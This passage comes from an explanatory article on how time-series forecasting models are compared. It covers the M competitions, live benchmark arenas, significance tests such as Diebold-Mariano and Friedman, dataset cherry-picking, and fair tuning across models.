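For forecasts up to 18 months ahead, Theta had the lowest sMAPE, at 10.89%, and the best network had 12.09%. The paper concludes that the statistical methods dominated on both error measures, but the MASE results were closer. The best network scored 0.93, which was better than two of the exponential smoothing methods (0.94 and 0.97) but worse than ARIMA (0.89).

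Makridakis and colleagues tested ten machine-learning methods, eight of which Ahmed and colleagues had already tested on the same series. The two studies ranked those eight differently. Nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the values that followed similar stretches of the past, fell from fifth in the earlier study to last in the later one. The sMAPE of one type of network dropped from 15.79% to 9.57%. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that different settings and software explain part of these differences. The two studies also preprocessed the data slightly differently.

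They warned that machine learning might do better on much longer series, which the learning curves of Cerqueira's team later supported for one-step forecasts.

### M4: a hybrid wins and pure machine learning loses

The M4 competition of 2018 used 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, an average of three exponential smoothing methods, and only one beat Naive 2.

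Slawek Smyl of Uber won the M4 competition with a method that combines exponential smoothing formulas with a recurrent neural network (described in Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition*). As *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) describes, the method has some parameters for each series and others that all the series share. It trains several copies of the model on random groups of series, uses validation errors to find which copies forecast each series best, and retrains each copy on the series it suits. It repeats the selection and retraining until the validation error starts to rise, then averages the forecasts of the best copies. The runner-up also averaged several methods, using weights that a machine-learning model had learned from features of each series.

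Löning and Király (2020), in *Forecasting with sktime*, compared the leading M4 entries with methods they ran themselves in sktime, a Python forecasting library. M4 used the overall weighted average (OWA), which divides a method's sMAPE and MASE by those of Naive 2 and averages the two ratios. Naive 2 therefore scores 1, and lower is better.

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | Daily | Hourly | All series |
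|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 0.778 | 0.836 | 1.046 | 0.440 | 0.833 |
| M4 runner-up | 0.799 | 0.858 | 1.019 | 0.484 | 0.847 |
| Best statistical method (a Theta variant) | 0.776 | 0.904 | 0.996 | 1.009 | 0.876 |
| Comb | 0.886 | 0.930 | 0.982 | 1.506 | 0.914 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.859 | 0.941 | 1.071 | 0.634 | 0.926 |
| Random forest (added in 2020) | 0.967 | 0.994 | 1.078 | 0.493 | 0.994 |

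The overall order doesn't hold at every data frequency. On daily series, the winner was worse than Naive 2, and Comb was the best method in the table. On hourly series, the best pure machine-learning entry easily beat both statistical methods. So did the random forest, an average of many decision trees, which comes last overall but wasn't significantly worse than the winner on hourly data. Weekly, daily and hourly series make up only 5,000 of the 100,000, so they hardly affect the overall ranking. A competition with mostly hourly data might have led forecasters to the opposite conclusion about machine learning.

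Entrants also used different amounts of data. The statistical methods fitted each series on its own, while the two leading entries learned from many series at once. Löning and Király consider such a comparison unfair if the organisers don't make the difference explicit. For a forecaster with thousands of related series, though, a procedure that can learn from all of them has a real advantage.

### Repeating M4 in new software

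Löning and Király also reran the M4 organisers' baseline methods. The naive forecasts matched the published ones, and the sMAPEs of the statistical methods differed by up to about 5%. The simple feedforward network's sMAPE was 5% to 62% lower than published, depending on the frequency of the data, and the simple recurrent network's was 9% to 33% lower. Löning and Király think improvements in the underlying software are the likely cause.

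This changed a ranking. In M4, the recurrent network had a worse average sMAPE rank among the 12 baselines than Naive 2, at 8.3 against 6.7. In the replication, its rank was slightly better, at 6.8 against 7.0. Both networks still had a worse OWA than Naive 2, so although M4 had understated the accuracy of simple networks, correcting this didn't make them competitive.

The replication also tested whether it pays to tune the look-back window. Löning and Király compared a default window with one chosen separately for each series from ten lengths between 3 and 24 steps. The table gives OWAs:

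| Method | Weekly, default | Weekly, tuned | Hourly, default | Hourly, tuned | All, default | All, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.015 | 0.967 | 0.493 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 1.047 |
| XGBoost | 1.113 | 1.031 | 0.496 | 0.746 | 1.088 | 1.131 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.218 | 1.147 | 0.544 | 0.751 | 1.197 | 1.205 |

Tuning improved forecasts on the weekly series but made them worse overall, especially on the hourly series. The default window was meant to cover a full season, which is 24 steps for hourly data, so the search could only keep or shorten it. The search compared windows on a single validation period as long as the forecast horizon, which was 48 hours for the hourly data. A short window can easily win by luck over two days. The result is evidence against tuning on one short validation period, but it doesn't show that window length is unimportant.

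### Results after the test data are public

Pure machine learning later caught up on M4. The 2019 paper on N-BEATS, a neural network with no statistical component, reported an error about 3% lower than the winner's. This is good evidence that such networks can forecast these series well, which the six pure machine-learning entries in 2018 had put in doubt. It is weaker evidence that N-BEATS is better than the winner, because the test data were public by then.

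A new method can appear to beat a competition winner by chance, even if no one cheats. If 20 research groups each develop a method exactly as good as the winner, and their measured errors differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9% better on average. Its developers are also the most likely to publish. Smyl, the winner, had to submit before anyone knew the outcome.

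Another problem is that a foundation model's training data may include the public series, unless its developers trained it only on artificial series.

### M5: boosted trees win

M5 reversed the M4 result for machine learning. Notes on the *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020) record that the winning method was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark and that the top 50 competitors used LightGBM, a boosted-tree program. The winner, YeonJun In, was an undergraduate with no forecasting experience. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues) calls the success of tree-based methods potentially the most eye-catching result and notes that these methods clearly beat the deep-learning entries.

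Several things changed between M4 and M5, so the reversal has no single explanation. The M5 sales series were closely related, which helps models that learn from many series at once. Teams also received prices, promotions and special events as inputs, and many series contained long runs of zeros, which conventional methods forecast badly. Many more people took part. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, accept that M5 is strong evidence for complex methods but point out that it was the first such result after four decades in which simple methods had held up.

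The competition scored forecasts for 42,840 series, including totals for stores, departments and states as well as individual products. The improvement over the benchmark was larger for the totals than for the individual products.

Boosted trees didn't guarantee a good result. Fewer than one in ten teams beat the best benchmark, which applies exponential smoothing to each product in each store and adds up the forecasts. A retailer that looked only at the top of the leaderboard would choose boosted trees, but most teams would have done better with the benchmark.

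Validation could help separate good teams from the rest. Makridakis and his co-organisers say that measuring accuracy reliably on held-out data was critically important in M5, particularly for flexible machine-learning methods with many possible inputs and settings. Teams could rely on the 28 days scored on the leaderboard or test their models on several earlier periods.

The formula for the expected best of $n$ trials shows how much this can matter. Suppose configurations differ in true error with variance $p$, and luck on one validation period adds variance $l$. If a team averages the errors over $k$ independent periods, the variance from luck falls to $l/k$, and the expected gain on the test data from choosing the best of $n$ configurations is

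$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p+l/k}}\;e(n).$$

With $p=l=1$, the gain is $0.71\,e(n)$ for one validation period and $0.91\,e(n)$ for five, so the same number of trials of the same model yields 29% more improvement with five periods. Two teams with identical software and tuning budgets can therefore finish far apart if they use different numbers of validation periods.

### Live arenas

A model pretrained on a large collection of series can learn about the test period even when the test data is hidden. For example, a developer might train a model on bus passenger numbers from the same months for which a benchmark tests metro passenger numbers. The model could then have learned about events that no real forecaster would have known in advance.

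*TS-Arena* (2025), a platform for energy series, avoids this by accepting forecasts only before the outcome exists. Each round gives the models the latest 1,000 values of every series and closes before the next value arrives. The platform started with 186 series of electricity prices, consumption and generation. It runs foundation models at their developers' default settings, without tuning them for the task.

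The platform's developers filled the leaderboard by backtesting models on 2025 data, not by collecting live forecasts. They included each model only from its release date onward. They ranked the models by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with one game for each pair of models in each round.

| Model | Rounds | Elo | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1,289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1,270 | 0.682 |
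| Moirai-2 (small) | 1,150 | 1,263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1,240 | 0.747 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

On the usual chess Elo scale, Chronos-2's 19-point lead over TiRex means it would be expected to win about 53% of their rounds, and its lead over the seasonal naive forecast corresponds to about 89%. TiRex has the lower average MASE, but it joined in May and Chronos-2 joined in October, so Chronos-2's average may cover harder months. Elo avoids this problem because it compares models only in rounds that both entered.

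The Elo ratings have intervals of about ±70 to ±100 points, which overlap for the leading models. The platform calculates these intervals by shuffling the order of the rounds 500 times, so they measure how much a rating depends on that order, but not how much it would change in a different year.

Fixing the context at 1,000 values can also affect the ranking. This context covers ten days of 15-minute data, far less than TimesFM-2.5 or Chronos-2 can use.

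A newer arena covers more fields. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, collect 17 live datasets, including river levels, cryptocurrency prices and Wikipedia page views, and report results for the ten without interruptions. They tested eight foundation models and four classical methods over one month. The table shows average ranks among the 12, by RMSE for point forecasts and by CRPS for whole distributions:

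| Model | Rank by RMSE | Rank by CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |

On three established benchmarks with fixed historical data, Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 rank highest by CRPS. Wen and colleagues emphasise that the CRPS ranking on live data is very different, and attribute most of the difference to how well models cope with changing data. But the same three models lead the live ranking by RMSE, so live data alone can't explain the reversal in the CRPS ranking. The live datasets also differ from those in the older benchmarks.

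The way the platform handles forecasts might also affect the rankings. If a model supplies only a single number, the platform treats it as a distribution with no spread, so CRPS equals the absolute error. All three models can produce full distributions, yet they rank close to the classical methods by CRPS. This could be because their distributions are poorly calibrated or because the platform didn't receive them, and the published results don't rule out the second explanation.

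The live ranking was also unstable. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each ranked first by CRPS in one of four weekly snapshots, while Moirai-2.0 led the monthly table. Live data prevent leakage, but one month of data isn't enough to establish which foundation model is best.

In the AI Weather Quest, an ongoing competition run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), teams forecast the weather several weeks ahead in real time. The first two 13-week periods, from September 2025 to February 2026, had 42 teams, according to ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest*. *Insights from the AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate approach in the first period was to correct the output of physical weather simulations with machine learning. As in M4, a hybrid beat the purely data-driven methods.

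### Do competitions rank models or teams?

The best argument for competitions is that entrants want their own methods to win, so they tune them as well as they can. In an ordinary paper, researchers have little reason to tune rival models well, and many don't. Competition organisers also measure the results on data that no entrant has seen, so it is hard to design a fairer test for finding a procedure that works.

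Forecasting competitions rank whole procedures, which makes it difficult to say why one won. If the top 50 teams in M5 all used LightGBM, the differences among their results must come from inputs, preprocessing, validation, averaging and luck.

Popularity also affects which type of model comes first. Suppose two models are equally good, and entries using either have errors that average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02 because teams differ in skill and luck. If 100 teams enter model A and five enter model B, the best A entry has an expected error of 0.550 and the best B entry 0.577. Model A will probably win because more teams used it. M4 had only six pure machine learning entries, so their poor results are weak evidence of how well the best possible entry could do.

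Popularity alone is unlikely to explain the M5 result. If 80% of the teams had used boosted trees and the choice of model made no difference, the chance that all of the top 50 used them would be about 1 in 70,000. But the teams weren't independent, since they published around 650 notebooks of code during the competition and many entries could have been based on the same few. The evidence for boosted trees on this kind of data is strong, but it comes from fewer than 50 separate attempts.

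Competitions also can't rank methods that nobody enters. *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next (2026)* examines contests in which teams predicted values at unmeasured locations from measurements elsewhere. In one of them, no team entered a well-established method that also uses related variables, such as elevation. The researchers therefore ran 25 methods on the original test sets, using only the information that the original teams had, and placed them on the old leaderboards. This fills in missing entries, but one group runs all the methods, and the results are already public.

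A more direct remedy is to record what each team did. M5 encouraged teams to submit their code and a description of their method. In the AI Weather Quest, teams document their training data and computing infrastructure, so readers can check whether a higher-ranked team had more data or computing power.

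## Whether a changed ranking is a real difference

A ranking can change because a choice helps one model more than another, or because of luck. If the cause was luck, repeating the experiment might restore the old order. Researchers use significance tests to tell the two apart, and each test is for a slightly different hypothesis.

### How often luck reverses a ranking

Suppose two models are equally good and researchers compare them under two setups. Each measured gap between them is noise, equally likely to favour either model. The ranking reverses half the time if the noise in the two comparisons is independent, and less often if they share part of the noise because they use the same test data. For normally distributed gaps with correlation $\rho$, the chance of a reversal is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is still about 20% when $\rho$ is 0.8.

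The noise has four main sources:

- **Random seeds** set a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, so two training runs give different errors. Some papers report only the best run. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) averages three runs of every model, but points out that the paper on a model called EntroPE reports the best of five. With normally distributed errors, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.
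- **The hyperparameter search** can end at different settings when researchers repeat it, as it did for the four Nordic electricity networks.
- **A short test period** may contain no holidays or a single price spike that decides the result. Lago and colleagues found electricity studies that tested on one week, and one that tested on a single day. They recommend at least a year, so that the test covers rare events such as several power plants undergoing maintenance at once.
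- **A small set of datasets** may happen to suit one of the models.

Repeating the training reduces only the noise from random seeds. Averaging 100 runs on one test month gives a precise estimate of a model's error for that month, but the ranking could still change the next month.

Researchers can test for an interaction by measuring how much the gap between two models changes. On the electricity data in the opening section, a plain transformer's error was 0.005 lower than Crossformer's when the models had series-specific parameters and 0.005 higher when they didn't. Each of the four errors was the mean of three runs, and one had a standard deviation of 0.003 across runs. If the other three had the same standard deviation, each gap would be about 2.0 standard errors from zero, and the 0.010 change in the gap would be 2.9. Significance at the 5% level takes about 2.3 with this few runs, so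 the interaction would be significant even though neither gap would be.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two sets of forecasts of the same series. For day-ahead electricity prices, it works like this:

1. For each test day, add up model A's absolute errors over the 24 hours, and do the same for model B.
2. Subtract B's total from A's. The result, $\Delta_d$, is positive on days when B was better.
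3. Compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of these differences over all $N$ test days.
4. Compute the statistic

$$\text{DM}=\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

and compare it with a standard normal distribution. Values outside ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

The test works with other losses too, such as squared error or the trading profit a forecast forgoes.

Suppose B's daily loss is 0.30 euros lower on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 4 euros. The test statistic is 0.40 after 28 days, 1.43 after a year and 2.03 after two years, so an advantage of this size is barely significant even with two years of data.

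The test assumes that the mean, variance and autocorrelation of the differences stay the same throughout the test period. This assumption fails if one model is better before an energy crisis and the other is better after it, and the average difference then doesn't represent either period.

The formula above also assumes that the differences are uncorrelated from day to day. If each has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, the variance of the mean is 1.6 times as large, and the two-year statistic drops from 2.02 to 1.60. Correlation within a day matters even more. A model that forecasts 9:00 too high will probably forecast 10:00 too high too, so treating the 24 hours as separate observations could inflate the statistic by a factor of up to $\sqrt{24}$, or 4.9. Step 1 adds the hours together to avoid this. Lago and colleagues also suggest a version with a separate test for each hour, which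 shows when in the day a model is better. With 24 tests at the 5% level, one or two can be expected to be significant by chance.

For forecasts several steps ahead, neighbouring errors overlap, so researchers add twice the estimated autocovariances to the variance. In short samples the total can be negative, and the test statistic can't be computed because it requires the total's square root. For example, with a variance of 1 and two autocovariances of −0.3, the total is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently at sample sizes used in practice, and compare several remedies, including variance estimators that are always positive.

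### The Giacomini-White test

The Diebold-Mariano test asks which forecasts were better on average. Giacomini and White wanted to know which method will do better in the future, so their test asks whether anything known today predicts tomorrow's winner. In its simplest form, researchers regress each day's loss difference on a constant and the previous day's difference:

$$\Delta_d=\phi_0+\phi_1\Delta_{d-1}+\varepsilon_d$$

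If the two methods have the same expected accuracy whatever happened the day before, both coefficients are zero. The test statistic for this hypothesis must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level. Without $\phi_1$, the test reduces to the Diebold-Mariano test.

Suppose A's loss is 2 euros lower than B's in volatile weeks and 2 euros higher in calm weeks, and that the two are equally common. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test will usually find no significant difference. But if A wins one day, the week is probably volatile, so A will probably win the next day too. The Giacomini-White test can detect this pattern, and a forecaster can use the pattern to decide when to switch models.

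The test treats estimation error as part of the method, which requires a calibration window that doesn't grow during the test period. It therefore suits rolling windows but not expanding ones.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that the hypothesis under test can't be true when researchers use rolling windows. The problem is easiest to see with squared errors. Let $m$ be the expected price given everything known today, and let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the two forecasts. The expected difference in loss is

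$$(f_A-m)^2-(f_B-m)^2,$$

which is zero only if both forecasts are equally far from $m$. The hypothesis requires this every day, and two different models will almost never manage it. A significant result is therefore weak evidence on its own, and readers also need the size and direction of the average difference.

Researchers comparing many models on one series can compute a model confidence set instead of testing every pair. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, construct a set of models that contains the best one with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, by Bernardi and Catania, describes the procedure as a sequence of tests of equal accuracy. If a test rejects equal accuracy, researchers remove the worst model and test the rest again, stopping at the first test that doesn't reject. When the data are uninformative, many models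 remain in the set. If ten remain, researchers can't tell from the data which is best, but the ten may still differ in accuracy.

### Tests across datasets

A model that wins on one series may lose on the next, so general claims about a model need a test across datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) stresses that the sample size in such a test is the number of datasets. A benchmark of 14 datasets has a sample size of 14, even if some of them contain millions of observations.

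The sign test counts the datasets on which each of two models has the lower error. If the models are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning on any dataset, and its number of wins follows a binomial distribution. The test assumes that the datasets are independent, and it gives small and large wins the same weight.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences between two models' scores. Researchers rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring the sign, and add up the ranks of each model's wins. With 14 datasets, the result is significant at the 5% level if the smaller of the two sums is 21 or less. Demšar recommends this test for comparing two models.

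For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. Researchers rank all $k$ models on each of $N$ datasets and compute each model's average rank $R_j$. Equally good models would all average about $(k+1)/2$, and the statistic measures how far the actual averages are from this value:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

The Friedman statistic for comparing $k$ models approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom if there are more than about ten datasets and five models. Like the sign test, the Friedman test assumes independent datasets and ignores the size of the differences.

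### iPatch against iTransformer

Brigato and colleagues built a model called iPatch to show how easily a new model can appear to be the best. It combines iTransformer's attention across series with PatchTST's attention across segments of time. The February 2025 version of their paper, *Position*, compares iPatch with the five models from their tuning experiment on the same 14 datasets.

iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, and the other five models had average ranks from 3.43 to 3.71. The squared distances from 3.5 add up to 0.286, which makes the Friedman statistic 1.14 and the p-value 0.95. Six equally good models would produce differences in rank at least this large 95% of the time.

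Brigato's team then ran a sign test on every pair of models. Only one result stood out: iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 and concludes that iPatch is significantly better. The exact probability that one of two equal models wins at least 11 times is

$$\frac{\binom{14}{11}+\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}}=\frac{364+91+14+1}{16{,}384}=0.029.$$

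This is the one-sided p-value, which is appropriate if the researchers decided beforehand to test only whether iPatch is better. The two-sided value, which also includes the chance of 11 or more wins for iTransformer, is 0.057, just above the 5% level.

Six models make 15 pairs, and testing all of them will often produce a significant result by luck. If the pairs were independent and all the models equal, at least one pair would be at least as lopsided as 11 to 3 in 59% of such experiments. The pairs share models, so the true figure is somewhat lower. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the 15 tests, giving a threshold of 0.0033, and iPatch would have needed 13 wins to meet it. Holm's correction is less strict overall but applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so it doesn't help.

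The paper presents the difference between iPatch and iTransformer as the one significant result among all the pairs, so the test needs a correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing these two models was the natural choice because iPatch is a modified iTransformer, and no correction would be necessary if Brigato's team had committed to that single test in advance.

The datasets aren't fully independent either. ETTh1 and ETTm1 come from one electricity transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 come from another. iPatch won on all four. Counting each transformer once leaves 9 wins out of 12 and a two-sided p-value of 0.15.

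The size of the differences also weakens the case. In about half of iPatch's 11 wins, its error was lower by about 1% or less, while its three losses were by 5%, 12% and 26%. In the Wilcoxon test, the losses have a rank sum of 37, which would have to be 21 or less for the result to be significant. Demšar's example, which compares a tuned decision tree with an untuned one, has the same score of 11 to 3 once the two ties are split. The losses there were small, so the rank sum was 12 and the result was significant.

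### What a non-significant result leaves open

*Position* treats the Friedman p-value of 0.95 as showing that there is no real champion, but the test can't establish that. A p-value of 0.95 does not mean there is a 95% probability that the models are equal, and 14 datasets are too few to detect modest differences.

Suppose iPatch is better than iTransformer on 70% of the datasets researchers might try. A two-sided sign test on 14 datasets needs 12 wins for significance at the 5% level, and iPatch would get them only 16% of the time. Even with an 80% win rate, the test would reach significance less than half the time. With 50 datasets, the chance of detecting a 70% win rate rises to 78%.

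The Friedman test has the same weakness. In the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up, when six models are compared on 14 datasets, the average ranks of two models must differ by about 2.0 for the difference to be significant. The average ranks of the best and worst of Brigato's six models differ by 0.64. Several of the models could therefore be consistently better than others by a few percent without the test detecting it.

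Many papers test on even fewer datasets. *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* reports that its model significantly beats six of eight rivals on nine datasets, using the Wilcoxon test at the 10% level. Its 9–0 wins over three rivals have two-sided p-values of 0.004 and remain significant after correcting for eight comparisons. Its 6–3 win over TimeMixer has a two-sided p-value of at least 0.055, whatever the sizes of the differences, so it wouldn't be significant after the correction.

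### Averages, mean ranks and win counts

A results table usually ends with a summary row, and the choice of summary can decide the winner. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, criticise long-horizon forecasting for declaring models state of the art on the basis of marginal reductions in average error. Brigato's six models show how little such a claim may mean. The last column counts the datasets on which each model has the lowest MSE:

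| Model | Average MSE | Average rank | First places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 3.71 | 3 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 3.50 | 2 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 3.71 | 1 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 3.57 | 3 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 3.43 | 3 |
| iPatch | 0.604 | 3.07 | 2 |

iTransformer has the best average error, but it ties for the worst average rank and has the fewest first places. iPatch has the best average rank, while DLinear, TimeMixer and TimeXer share the lead on first places. The paper's main results table repeats TimeMixer's ETTm2 error in the Electricity row, so the count here uses the 0.156 that the paper gives elsewhere. With the repeated figure, DLinear would lead alone with four.

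Datasets with large errors dominate the averages, as they did in the tuning experiment. Demšar doubts that errors from unrelated datasets are comparable enough to average. Ranks avoid this problem but discard the size of the differences between models. A count of first places records only the best model on each dataset, so a model that comes second on all 14 datasets scores zero.

Average ranks also depend on which other models are compared. Before iPatch was added, iTransformer tied for first place with an average rank of 2.93. iPatch beat it on 11 of the 14 datasets, which added 11/14 to iTransformer's average and moved it into a tie for last. DLinear lost to iPatch on only seven datasets, so it caught up with iTransformer even though neither model's errors had changed. A direct test between two models, such as the sign test, doesn't depend on which other models are included.

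Leaving out part of the benchmark can also change which model ranks first. On six of the datasets, Brigato's team averaged the MSE over three of the four forecast horizons, leaving out a different one each time. TimeXer came first when they left out the 96-step or the 192-step forecasts, DLinear when they left out the 336-step forecasts, and iTransformer when they left out the 720-step forecasts.

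Grouping the results differently can also change how often a model ranks first. In its original paper, iTransformer had the lowest MSE in 33% of the comparisons when each dataset and horizon counted separately, and in 71% after its developers averaged over the horizons and merged the four ETT datasets into one.

### Choosing datasets that favour a model

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues measured how much the choice of datasets alone can change a ranking. They scored seven classical methods and six neural networks by sMAPE on standard datasets, including parts of M3, M4 and M5. For each model, they then looked for the subset of datasets on which it ranked highest.

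The study compared 13 models and describes four datasets as the usual number. Depending on which four were chosen, six of the models (46%) could come first, and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%, but 77% of the models could still reach the top three.

These figures are upper limits. To find the most flattering four datasets, a researcher would have to run every model on every dataset and then search through at least 700 combinations. A researcher who chose four datasets before seeing any results would name the wrong winner less often. However, selective publication can produce the same bias without any search, as it can with the choice of starting dates.

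Models whose results vary widely between datasets are the easiest to present as winners. Exponential smoothing and NHITS, a successor to N-BEATS, had the best median ranks over all the datasets, and exponential smoothing was the steadier of the two. Informer and TCN, a convolutional network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could still make Informer rank first by selecting up to five datasets, or TCN by selecting six.

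## Equal settings or equal effort: what makes a comparison fair

A significance test can show that one forecasting procedure beat another by more than luck would explain, but not that the comparison was fair, which depends on what the researchers wanted to find out. Forecasting papers ask three different questions and usually answer all of them with the same kind of results table.

### Three quantities a comparison can estimate

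**Default performance** is a model's error with the settings its developers supply. It matters to people who will run the model without tuning it.

**Budgeted performance** is the error a model reaches after a stated amount of tuning. If $\hat c_n$ is the configuration with the lowest validation error after $n$ trials, the budgeted performance of model A is

$$T_A(n)=\text{E}\left[L_A(\hat c_n)\right],$$

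where $L_A$ is the test error, as before. A team that can afford 40 trials needs $T_A(40)$.

**A component effect** is the change in error when researchers add, remove or replace one part of a model and keep everything else fixed. It matters to model designers who want to know which parts work.

These quantities can favour different models even on the same data. Moretti and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also tested TimeMixer and iTransformer with and without series-specific parameters. These are the MSEs on electricity consumption, 96 steps ahead:

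| Model | With series-specific parameters | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| TimeMixer | 0.151 | 0.180 |
| iTransformer | 0.139 | 0.154 |

TimeMixer's original code includes such parameters, and iTransformer's doesn't. In their original forms, TimeMixer has the lower error, 0.151 against 0.154. But iTransformer wins by 0.012 when both models have the parameters and by 0.026 when neither does. Removing them raises TimeMixer's error by 19%, about ten times its original lead over iTransformer. TimeMixer is the better choice between the two original versions, but the experiment is no evidence that the rest of its architecture is better.

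The effect of a component depends on the model it is added to. On road traffic, adding the same parameters hardly changes TimeMixer's error (0.464 with them, 0.463 without) but raises iTransformer's from 0.409 to 0.435. "Everything else fixed" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the same learning rate and number of layers, or the same tuning procedure. A network with extra parameters may need a lower learning rate, so tuning both versions with the same budget is the better test.

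In one such test, Moretti and colleagues replaced iTransformer's attention across series with a plain feedforward layer. Surprisingly, the error barely changed on electricity, weather and traffic data, and it fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on solar power data.

Zhao and colleagues measure component effects on a larger scale. Their TimeRecipe benchmark splits forecasting networks into modules, such as normalization and trend removal, and tests more than 100 combinations of them in over 10,000 experiments. They leave out foundation models because changing one module of a pretrained network can disrupt the rest.

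### The case for identical settings

The argument for giving every model the same settings has three premises:

1. A comparison of models should vary only the model.
2. Settings such as the learning rate and the look-back window also affect the error.
3. If the settings differ between models, the difference in error therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the settings.

It follows that every model should run with the same learning rate, the same window and so on.

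Using the same settings for every model can still favor one of them. Suppose model A has an error of 0.40 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.43 at 0.0001, while model B has the reverse. Either shared learning rate makes one model look better, although both reach 0.40 when tuned. Shared values, such as the 96-step look-back window, also often come from an earlier paper whose model they suited. Some settings don't exist in every model. DLinear, for example, has no setting for the number of layers.

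The forecasting task itself must be identical for all models, with the same test dates, horizon, error measure and access to information. Moretti and colleagues show how much access to information matters on solar power data, where calendar features cut PatchTST's MSE from 0.225 to 0.196 and DLinear's from 0.285 to 0.246. They also advise against combining new results with published ones unless the evaluation setup is the same.

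### The case for tuning each model separately

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Forecasters who use a model will choose settings that suit it.
2. The best settings differ between models.
3. Researchers can find good settings with validation data, without touching the test data.

So each model should compete at its own tuned settings.

The third premise is true only within the limits of the search, and those limits depend on the resources of whoever runs it. A laboratory with more computing power can run more trials. Even with the same number of trials, it can give its own model a wider search space. Suppose two teams tune the same model by random search. The first varies only the learning rate, and its trial errors have a mean of 0.400 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The second also varies the preprocessing and the window, which raises the mean to 0.410 and the standard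 deviation to 0.020. By the formula for the expected best of $n$ trials, the second team has the lower expected error from the third trial onwards. After 40 trials, its expected best error is 0.367, compared with 0.389 for the first team, a 6% improvement with the same model.

Researchers also know their own model better than the rival models and have a good idea of which settings suit it best. Using the search spaces that the rivals' developers published reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

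Equal effort is harder to judge for foundation models, because the user does no tuning but the developers may have trained many versions and kept the one that did best on public benchmarks. A forecaster choosing a model can ignore that work because it is already done, but a researcher who wants to know whether the architecture is better has to account for it.

Tuning each model separately is still the better default for most comparisons. Its main bias comes from the tuning budget and the search space, which researchers can report and vary. The bias from identical settings is harder to see, because results at one shared setting don't show how the models would perform at another.

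### A model card for forecasting

Neither approach works if readers can't tell what a model contains. Moretti and colleagues propose a model card, a short form that developers fill in for each model. It covers:

- the length of the input window, how the model handles missing values, and whether it can forecast series that weren't in its training data
- which parameters all series share and which are specific to one series
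- scaling, other transformations and extra inputs such as calendar features
- how the model processes each series over time, and how memory and computing time grow with the length of the series
- how it links different series, if it does, and how the cost grows with their number

The card would have shown the difference between TimeMixer and iTransformer. But it has no field for the tuning budget, the search space, the calibration window or how often the model is refitted, and a fair comparison needs these details of the procedure as well as those of the model.

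Moretti and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that better datasets and consistent tuning would be enough to fix forecasting benchmarks. They agree that both are necessary, but reply that a well-tuned comparison of two models that differ in five ways still can't show which difference mattered. The second is that whole-system benchmarks have driven progress elsewhere, as ImageNet did in image recognition, and that the M competitions showed the value of learning from many series at once. They call this approach brittle because it makes it too easy to credit the wrong component. The second objection is right about budgeted performance, though, because a forecaster who needs accurate forecasts next month can use a whole-system benchmark without knowing why one system beat the others.

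### A protocol in nine steps

The following protocol estimates budgeted performance. Several steps come from the guidelines that Lago and colleagues wrote for research on electricity prices.

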